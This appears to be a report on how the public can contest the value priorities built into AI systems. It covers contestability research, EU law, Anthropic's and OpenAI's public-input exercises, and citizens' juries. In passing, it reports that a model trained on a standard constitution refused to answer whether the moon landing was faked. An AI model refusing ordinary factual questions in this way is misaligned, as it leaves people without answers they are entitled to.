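To challenge the priority, the jobseeker needs to know that the agency gave up explainability for two points of accuracy, and whom to ask to reconsider. A list of the factors in her own case won't include this information. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) criticises most work on explaining AI because it is hard for the public to understand, covers only the model, and gives people no way to change anything. The paper argues that transparency is meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and makes it possible for them to act.

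The design of Amazon's Mechanical Turk kept workers from sharing information about the people who hired them. Researchers built Turkopticon, a separate website where workers could report bad employers, which let them compare experiences and act together to get better jobs. Jobseekers could likewise compare refusal letters and discover that a cut-off was excluding a whole group, which none of them could see from one letter.

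Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable AI by Design*, offer a framework for building such opportunities into a system from the start. They drew it from earlier research and divided it into five features of the system and six practices for the organisation that develops and runs it. The features are:

1. built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour;
2. interactive control over automated decisions, so that people can correct or add to what the system uses;
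3. explanations of the system's behaviour;
4. ways to request human review and intervention;
5. tools that let the people affected, or third parties, scrutinise the system.

The practices are safeguards before development, an "agonistic" approach to building the model, quality assurance during development, quality assurance after release, plans for reducing risks, and oversight by third parties. The agonistic approach follows Mouffe in treating disagreement as something to work with rather than remove.

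Most of the features would help the jobseeker challenge the decision to refuse her, while the practices offer more ways to challenge the priority itself. An agency could install all five features and still never reconsider its cut-off. The framework shows designers where people could intervene, but it does not oblige an organisation to change anything in response.

Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to gain control and influence algorithms* that nobody can list in advance every reason a system should respond to, which gives designers a reason to want complaints. They illustrate this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts.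 The bomb explodes while this robot is still proving irrelevant facts, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

Designers can't consider everything, and if they consider too little, they miss something important. Circumstances also change, as when a navigation system sent drivers towards wildfires in California. Inviting stakeholders to the design meetings helps, but stakeholders can't foresee everything either, and the designers may have invited the wrong people. A complaint is useful because it points to a reason that everyone overlooked.

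Kuilman and colleagues suggest three things that designers can then change. For the jobseeker's complaint, they might work as follows:

- The context, meaning the data and circumstances the system takes into account. The agency could add jobseekers' own estimates of their prospects, as the Danish service did.
- The goal. The agency could predict who would benefit from the programme, instead of who will stay unemployed.
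- Saliency, meaning the patterns the system is able to pick up. The agency could choose a type of model that notices when a small group differs from the majority.

The same complaint may fit all three, so Kuilman and colleagues want a designer to investigate it rather than have the system adjust itself. They also want designers to document value conflicts so that later teams know why the system has its current goal. The paper is a conceptual argument and includes no trial. The proposal also relies on people complaining, and a jobseeker who doesn't know that a model affected her rejection can't point out what the model missed.

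### Changing the weight of an argument

If an agency has recorded its reasons as an argument graph, a challenger can point to the part she disputes. In quantitative argumentation, the graph's arrows show support as well as attack, and each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. A formula then raises or lowers that score according to the supporting and attacking arguments.

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) also give each arrow a weight. They describe the base score as a prior belief in an argument and the weight as its relevance to the discussion. These roughly match the two kinds of challenge to a priority. Someone who disputes the agency's facts would change a base score, and someone who thinks explanation should matter more would change a weight.

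Take the proposal "use the network", with a base score of 0.5. An argument from accuracy supports it with a strength of 0.6 and a weight of 1. An argument that staff cannot explain refusals attacks it with a strength of 0.8. Each argument counts for its strength times its weight. Under one common formula, the result is:

- base + (1 − base) × (support − attack), if support is at least as strong as attack;
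- base − base × (attack − support), if attack is stronger.

| Weight on the explanation argument | Attack | Strength of "use the network" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the agency adopts any proposal that scores above 0.5, the jobseeker has to convince it that the weight should be at least 0.75. These numbers are as disputable as the ones in a weighted score, but they show how far apart the two sides are.

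In a large graph, it is hard to see which arrows most affect the result, so Yin and colleagues measure how much a tiny change in each arrow's weight would alter it. In their example, a film scores 0.827 and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. The arrow from acting to the overall score has the most influence, but removing it only lowers the score to 0.802. Their program therefore adjusts all the weights in small steps until the score is close to the one the user wants.

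The program reached its target in every test on randomly generated graphs, with 100 graphs for each size or structure. It took under 13 seconds on average, even for the densest graphs. But each target was set halfway between the lowest and highest scores that the weights allowed, so a solution always existed. The graphs had no subject matter, and no users took part.

The program also works backwards from the desired answer. That is fine for a film recommendation, where the user's taste is the only standard, but an official in a public agency could use it to find weights that justify a decision she has already made. The committee should argue about the weights before calculating the result.

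### Carrying a correction over to later cases

If a reviewer changes the arguments in one jobseeker's case, the next person with the same problem may have to complain all over again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call this local contestation. Their system, ArgEval, allows global contestation, in which a correction also affects later cases. It works in four steps:

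1. A language model reads policy documents and lists the available options.
2. It builds a general argument graph for each option, with a score for each argument and a condition for when the argument applies, such as "the patient is elderly".
3. For each new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, and the system removes any argument whose condition is not met.
4. A fixed formula calculates how strongly to recommend each option.

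Since every case uses the same general graphs, a change to one of them carries over to every case that meets the argument's condition.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients who differed in age, sex, general fitness, tumour location and one genetic marker. An oncologist helped them write rules that labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient. That gave 3,240 labels to compare with the system's scores.

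The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, about the same as asking a language model directly (86.3% or 87.8%, depending on the model). The worst version matched only 44.3%, probably because a fault in a general graph affects every case that uses it.

To test contestation, they took a version that matched 80.1% of labels and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about a high dose of radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so the system would recognise when a tumour's location made surgery unsuitable. The match rate across all 360 patients rose to 87.8%, which meant about 250 more correct labels.

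This is a large gain from correcting one case, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the version and the patient and made the corrections themselves. The other patients varied in the same five respects, so a correction for one was likely to suit many others. The result was also only about three labels better than the same language model achieved without ArgEval. No doctors tried to contest anything, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

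Global correction also spreads mistakes. If one reviewer wrongly lowers the score of an argument, every later patient to whom that argument applies gets worse advice. A reviewer could even change a value priority without realising it. For example, lowering the score of an argument about side effects to fix one recommendation would put survival further above quality of life for everyone. An agency could let reviewers correct factual errors once they have tested the correction on past cases, and send any change that alters a priority back to the people who set it.

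### Revising a whole constitution

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for writing and revising the document of priorities (the "constitution") used to train a national AI model, with Denmark as the example. People draft, test, criticise and refine the constitution in a repeating cycle. Citizens can propose new provisions or contest existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens decides on these requests. Each provision should include its source and who wrote it, and the document has separate sections so that people can revise one without reopening the rest.

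The committee marks every provision as settled, underdetermined or contested. A settled provision has no serious objections outstanding. An underdetermined provision leaves something open on purpose, for example because the law differs between countries where people use the model. A contested provision has a main text and at least one minority text of equal standing. Suppose most Danes wanted the model to give its most accurate answer, but people who depend on welfare decisions wanted answers they could check. The constitution would contain both texts, with a record of who supported each.

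To get a provision marked as contested, a challenger must show that the disagreement survives informed deliberation, is shared by a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly, and a minority text can later become the main one. If the same group is in the minority in version after version, outsiders can see this and ask why. Beltoft and colleagues leave open how the model should behave while a provision is contested. It could present both views, follow the main text by default, or refer the question to a person.

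A computer simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 tested the procedure's resistance to bad faith. Half the committee were developers, and half were citizens chosen by lottery. Bad actors either proposed harmful provisions (capture) or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement (dilution). Each setting had 30 runs, and a run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless.

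| Bad actors' strategy | Largest share of bad citizens at which at least 95% of runs passed |
|---|---|
| Capture | 55% |
| Half capture, half dilution | 65% |
| Dilution | 80% |

These high figures depend on the assumption that every developer on the committee acts in good faith. If half of all citizens are bad actors, about three-quarters of the committee is still honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors, the typical share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 0% if they held a quarter.

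That assumption removes one of the main reasons to contest a priority, which is that the developer may have chosen it to suit itself. A committee that is 75% developers would resist hostile citizens very well, but it could also ignore sincere ones. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the process this way reduces citizens' power, and their only remedy for a committee that ignores citizens is to urge developers to take them seriously.

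The simulation also gives each provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, which honest committee members identify correctly 85% of the time. No such label exists when reasonable people disagree about accuracy and explanation, so the results apply more to sabotage than to value conflicts.

A right to contest priorities is much less useful without enough staff to meet a deadline. The committee fell behind even when everyone was honest, because it could handle 20 items per round and citizens submitted 20 proposals plus claims of disagreement. After 100 rounds, an average of 465 items were waiting, which would take about 23 more rounds to clear, and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the constitution.

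### What the law gives

The European Union's best-known right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. These rights apply directly when the automation is based on a contract or the person's consent. Public agencies more often rely on a law that authorises the automation, and that law has to provide its own safeguards.

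The Swedish agency could answer that its caseworkers make the decisions. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a score that a lender relies on heavily. A jobseeker could argue that the same reasoning covers a recommendation that caseworkers are supposed to follow in most cases. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the three kinds of evidence they describe. The right to express a point of view fairly directly supports their claim about extra evidence. Their claim that people can demand the results of alternative models is more ambitious, and they say only that it is arguable.

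The EU's AI Act has two provisions for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, credit and public services. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must identify who could be harmed and describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Article 86 gives people who are significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and its main elements.

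*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Article 27, because the later one is for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is in a different chapter, which had a starting date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

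None of these provisions lets a person contest the priority itself. Article 22(3) concerns the decision about the jobseeker, and Article 86 entitles her to an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an explanation is not enough even to overturn that decision. Article 27 comes closest, because an agency assessing its system could notice that a priority harms some group. But the agency carries out the assessment itself, and the article gives the jobseeker no right to dispute the assessment's conclusions.

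She might still defeat a priority in court if it breaks another law, such as a ban on discrimination or the Swedish duty to give reasons. The court would then rule out that option and leave the agency to choose among the lawful ones. If cut-offs of 40% and 50% are both lawful, she can contest the agency's choice between them only if the agency has created a procedure for it.

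## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

European law gives a jobseeker some rights over decisions about her, but no say in the principles a company writes for its chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of a 2023 experiment, states that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about 1,000 people how a model should behave. Both companies published much of what they heard and kept the final decision for themselves.

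### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic was already training Claude on a list of written principles, a method called constitutional AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology, explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that the public could help write these principles because they offer a direct way to steer a model.

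*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The organisers also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, but people who have never taken an interest in chatbots may want different things from them.

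Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on short statements on a version of Polis, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. They could read each other's statements but not reply, so they did not deliberate with one another.

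### How votes became principles

The organisers turned the results into a constitution in five steps:

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could.
2. They ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that rewards agreement across opinion groups. The software had found two groups.
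3. They split the statements into separate ideas and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95, the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged statements that made the same point.
5. They reworded each statement as an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Two or three people did the splitting and merging independently, then settled their differences by consensus. This limited any one editor's influence, but the work still involved decisions about values.

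The third step had the largest effect. The lowest-scoring statement included scored 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score, or more in one group to make up for less in the other. A statement that 70% of one group agreed with would be excluded even if everyone in the other group agreed with it. Statements that put one value above another tend to divide people, so this rule excludes many of the statements that would settle a value conflict.

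Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed with one another. The researchers scored how divided people were over each statement, from 0, when everyone voted the same way, to 1, when equal numbers agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement that 85% of voters support and 10% oppose. This is good evidence that Americans share many values for AI, but much weaker evidence that they would rank those values in the same order.

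Moderation also removed some real disagreements. The organisers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model the ability to report anything. That was a reasonable technical judgment in 2023. Two years later, the question had become a value priority, and OpenAI decided it in the written rules for its models, which forbade them to act as enforcers of the law and gave whistleblowing as an example.

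### What changed in the model

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles from the list. In the second, it compares pairs of answers, picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and learns from these choices. If two principles favour different answers, the draw decides which answer is picked. Over many comparisons, an idea that appears in six principles therefore has more influence than one that appears once.

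Repeating an idea in the constitution gives it more weight, so the organisers merged similar statements to avoid doing this by accident. They could instead have let the votes set the weights, by drawing principles with higher consensus scores more often. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, with the same data and settings. Huang and colleagues then compared them:

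| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every group |

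The two models were about equally capable. The clearest gain for the public constitution was on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The drop in bias was comparatively large in the disability category, and the public constitution, unlike the standard one, included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities.

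The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, and they treat the two models as equivalent in their abstract.

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that a constitution written by Americans produced a model whose answers were less like theirs. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public wanted an impartial chatbot, so the model more often declined to give political opinions. If they are right, people's opinions are a poor guide to the rules they want for an AI system, and a developer that trained a model to imitate the average American would have missed the public's wish for impartiality.

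The public model was more willing to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. The two constitutions differed in repetition and phrasing as well as content, so the public's values may not explain every difference between the models.

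The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. It mostly described what the model should do, whereas the standard one focused on what to avoid.

Only a little of this is known to have reached Claude. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, and it is not known whether any of the new text comes from the 2023 votes. Kevin Frazier, a writer on AI policy, claims that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution. His claim is consistent with the added principle, because participants had no power to approve or reject the final document.

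### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to experiment with new democratic processes for governing AI behaviour, a decision described in its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. Its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, awarded ten grants of $100,000 each. The teams built prototypes, which OpenAI was not obliged to use.

OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Participants' comments led to some changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's name for its model constitution, though the company said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

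OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more explicit about priorities than Anthropic's 2023 list. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Guidelines, which users can override just by changing the tone of a conversation, come last. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

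In August 2025 the company published the results of a larger exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write their comments in their own language. The process went as follows:

1. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.
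2. OpenAI gave the Model Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. The company called this the Model Spec Ranker.
3. Researchers compared the two sets of rankings and looked for subjects where they differed.
4. Researchers and models drafted changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to what participants wanted.
5. OpenAI reviewed the drafts internally and adopted some, deferred some and set others aside.

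Participants judged sets of four answers to sample prompts, without reading the Spec. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* includes one of the prompts, a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants could judge the answers without learning how a long document works, but they saw only examples the company had chosen and had no chance to point out omissions in the document. They also worked alone, so they gave their reasons without hearing anyone else's.

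On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts how often a person and the ranker put two answers in the same order, random guessing would score 50%. The ranker's earlier training also included data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its agreement with people may be due partly to that training rather than to the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be very weak evidence about the Spec.

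OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and checked whether the wording improved the ranker's agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The automated method could handle far more people, but OpenAI worried that a process with many automated parts would be harder to understand and might seem less legitimate.

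### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

Two summaries from other companies report the main outcomes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording on political content, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives a matching account of what OpenAI rejected.

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
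| Political content for a broad audience | Answers that the Spec already allowed but described unclearly | Reworded the rule | The old text left room for misreading |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Refused | Campaigns could target individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

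The October 2025 Model Spec includes the new wording on political content, which allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. The survey therefore changed the published document, but the change only clarified an existing limit, because the old version already allowed general political persuasion and forbade manipulation that exploits a person's or group's characteristics.

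The October document still restricted erotica, though it said OpenAI was exploring ways to allow it for adults. It also noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, so the survey confirmed a preference the company already knew about.

OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content. The Model Spec gives the example of a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but no argument tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could pretend to be him to get material for manipulating someone like him. Here, a user's freedom to get the most persuasive answer conflicts with protecting other people from manipulation.

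Participants could have weighed this conflict, but the survey didn't ask them to. OpenAI admits that they judged examples in isolation, "without weighing tradeoffs between principles". It then rejected their preference because of a risk it had not asked them to consider. LLMBase similarly argues that people may not fully evaluate safety during a short ranking exercise. That is a reason to give them more time and information, as well as a reason to overrule them. OpenAI could have gone back to the same people, explained the danger of targeted persuasion, and asked whether they would accept less personal answers to reduce it, but it did not check its final proposals with participants.

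The company also said that public input is less likely to change rules that are higher in the chain of command. This protects the most important safety rules from a badly designed survey. It also gives the public the most influence over defaults, which users can often change for themselves, and the least over rules that only the company can override.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since one of the three goals in the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A chatbot that wrote targeted propaganda or erotica could damage OpenAI's reputation, so the refusal and the deferral served the company whether or not the public reasons were sufficient. A decision record could separate these motives by listing commercial and legal risks alongside risks to the public. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

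According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from departments such as research, safety, product and legal approve the final text. OpenAI describes collective alignment as one of the ways it is trying "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But the survey reached only L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, because it informed a decision that OpenAI made.

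There is no clear sign of a second large round, although the March 2026 account still lists collective alignment among the feedback methods OpenAI is investing in. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 that covered relationships between chatbots and teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and how the model describes its own limits. The entry does not mention a public survey.

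### What discussion adds

Neither company had its participants talk to each other, but researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere did in a 2024 study called STELA. Members of four historically under-represented groups in the United States looked at sample answers from language models and discussed what they wanted from such systems. The researchers concluded that these discussions were a good way to bring out moral views that people hold but don't usually state.

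A ranking cannot show people's reasons well. Two people might both rank a chatbot's refusal to discuss a medical symptom last, one because she cannot afford a doctor and the other because he finds refusals patronising. A list of free clinics might satisfy her but would not satisfy him. In a group, each might also hear a reason that changed their mind. But STELA's few small groups could not represent everyone in their communities. It was also a study of a method, and Google DeepMind remained free to use or ignore the findings.

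The exercises can be compared on the three demands for an open procedure:

| Exercise | Transparency | Argument | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Good: the organisers published the votes, the code, the editing rules and both constitutions | Weak: statements and votes, with no replies | About 1,000 Americans, with no power over Claude |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Mixed: the company published the responses, but the internal review was private | Weak: participants wrote reasons that nobody had to answer | Over 1,000 people in 19 countries, with no power over the Spec |
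| STELA | A published study, with no product decision to explain | Stronger: people discussed their reasons in groups | Four communities that developers often overlook, with no power over a product |

The largest failing is in contestability. A participant who thought the editors had merged two different ideas, or that OpenAI had misread the survey, could complain in public, but neither exercise gave her a reviewer outside the company or a deadline for an answer. Anthropic's published data at least allow an outsider to rerun the selection with another threshold and show how the constitution would have changed. This is a useful check on the organisers' choices, but nobody is obliged to act on the result.

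### A People's AI Constitution Council

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes taking part of the final decision away from the companies. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, chosen to represent the country, would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing on AI, the council would select three model constitutions. Any company selling a model to the federal government would have to train it on one of the three.

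AI companies, research organisations, universities and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions to the Council, which would not write its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the submissions and evaluate how models trained on each one performed. If AI capabilities outgrew a constitution, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments. Later Councils could keep, amend or replace any constitution they inherited.

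A developer that ignored the Council would lose federal business, a consequence that neither company's survey had. Three months of preparation is also far longer than it takes to rank answers to 20 prompts. Because the Council would pick three constitutions, it would not have to find a single ranking of values for the whole country.

But the companies would keep much of the control. They could write several of the candidates, and each could adopt whichever winner suited it best. If the Council chose Anthropic's constitution as one of the three, Anthropic would not have to change anything. The Council's voting method matters for the same reason. Under a simple majority vote, 51 members could choose three nearly identical documents, while a proportional method would let a large minority secure one of them. The Council would have more power if it could send a draft back with changes before the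 first selection.

CAISI would have considerable influence too. It would help choose the training materials, report on the candidates and propose amendments, so a government that wanted a particular constitution could pressure the agency without interfering with the lottery. An independent body could prepare the briefing instead, with supporters and critics of each candidate presenting their own case.

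The purchasing rule also reaches only some users. A company could train one model for the government and leave its consumer chatbot unchanged. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard, which is plausible but untested. People in other countries use the same chatbots but would have no seat on the Council.

Two-year terms may be too slow as well. OpenAI published at least three versions of its Model Spec between February 2025 and August 2026. A company that had to follow the Council's exact text might have to wait for permission to fix an obvious mistake, but if it could make changes by itself, it could alter a priority and call the change a clarification. The Council would need a rule for distinguishing clarifications from changes in priority, and someone other than the company to apply it.

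The government would also need to test whether a model follows the constitution its developer has adopted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this in 2024. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios for its Model Spec, which shows that partial tests are possible. However, the company wrote both the rules and the test. The government's test would have to include cases where two principles conflict, because separate questions about honesty and kindness would not show which one the model prioritizes.

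Frazier presents the plan as a sketch and accepts that its details may have fatal flaws. Nobody has tried it. In a cheaper first trial, one company could let a similar panel decide a single disputed rule, such as the one on tailored political content. The company would commit in advance to publish and follow the panel's answer unless it could show an outside reviewer why it should not.

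## What happened in public services and design teams?

People outside the AI companies have tried small exercises of this kind. They have weighed accuracy against explanation in health care and criminal justice, and short delivery routes against need in a food charity. One American county asked residents chosen by lot to write rules for its use of AI.

### Accuracy or explanation?

Two citizens' juries in England considered the conflict between accuracy and explainability. A citizens' jury is a mini-public modelled on a trial jury. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 18 people sat on each jury for five days and compared three imaginary AI systems. One could explain its decisions fully but was the least accurate, another was the most accurate but gave no explanation, and the third fell in between on both. No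 system was better than another in both respects, so the jurors had to decide how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

Participants voted on which system to use in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme. In the two health settings, they favoured accuracy. In the other two, they gave explainability at least as much weight as accuracy.

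The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. Those who favoured accuracy cited the harm a wrong decision can do to a person and to society, and the benefits of more efficient services. Someone having a stroke, for example, needs the right treatment quickly and can do little with an explanation. Those who favoured explainability thought it would help staff find and correct bias, and help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that she lacked a certificate can get one.

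These reasons have more to do with features of a decision, such as how urgent it is and whether the person can act on an explanation, than with health or justice as such. Some medical decisions are more like the job application. A patient who is refused a place on a weight-loss programme because of a model's output has time to read an explanation and might be able to change something. The four settings differed in many ways at once, so the votes can't show which feature mattered most. A hospital would be overstating the result if it cited the juries as proof that patients don't need explanations.

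The jurors also knew exactly how accurate each system was, which a real buyer never does. Explanations can help staff notice that a model performs worse in their hospital than it did in testing, so explainability is partly a way of protecting accuracy. An exercise with fixed accuracy figures leaves out this benefit.

The study mainly compared participants' votes between settings, after they had been through the process. It is therefore better evidence of what 36 informed people preferred than of how far deliberation changed their minds. Even so, the result was evidence against some professionals' assumption that the public would insist on explanations in medicine.

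The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped commission the juries as part of its work on explaining AI decisions. In 2020, it and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance advising organisations to consider the setting when deciding what to explain. This advice fits what the jurors said, though the regulator also consulted industry and wrote the guidance itself.

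### Models that vote on where food goes

The jurors chose between imaginary systems, whereas *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) had stakeholders design an algorithm for a real organisation, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers collect surplus food from donors such as shops and drive it to organisations that feed people. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time, but that organisation may not serve the people in greatest need.

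Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's employees all took part. The method worked like this:

1. Each participant saw pairs of recipient organisations that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food, and chose which should get a donation.
2. A machine-learning program built a model of the participant's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever model represented them better.
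3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients.
4. The algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it.
5. A dispatcher at the charity sees the organisations with the most points and makes the final choice.

The researchers also asked participants how much each group's votes should count. The employees ended up with the most weight and the donors with the least. To see why the weights matter, suppose there are three possible recipients, and first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

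| Model | Nearby pantry | School a few miles away | Distant shelter in the poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donor | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Average with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

If every model has equal weight, the school gets the food. If the employee's model counts for 40% and the donor's for 10%, the shelter gets it, even though nobody's preferences have changed. How much weight each group gets is therefore a value priority too, and WeBuildAI deserves credit for asking participants about it.

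Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on records of past donations. It would have sent more food to organisations in poorer areas than the dispatchers had, without making the trips noticeably longer. For those donations, efficiency and need conflicted less than they seemed to, and the dispatchers had been missing options that served both. Building the models also showed the employees that their decisions were inconsistent. Participants felt confident that their models represented them and thought the process was fairer.

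A test on old records shows where the algorithm would have sent the food, but not whether dispatchers would have followed the recommendations or whether a distant shelter could have used everything it received. Participants also built their models individually, so the Borda count settled many of the disagreements that a jury would settle through discussion. If a volunteer ranks the shelter last because she wrongly thinks it has no refrigerator, her model will keep ranking it low because nobody has had a chance to correct her.

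### Experts and an autonomous weapon

Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, gave discussion a more central place. They used a "value deliberation process" developed by a researcher named Pigmans, which tries to build mutual understanding by having people talk about values before they return to solutions. It has eight steps:

1. The group sets out the options.
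2. Participants list arguments for and against each one.
3. They rank the options.
4. They name the values that each option promotes or threatens.
5. They discuss those values.
6. They rank the options again.
7. They compare the two rankings.
8. They reflect on the process.

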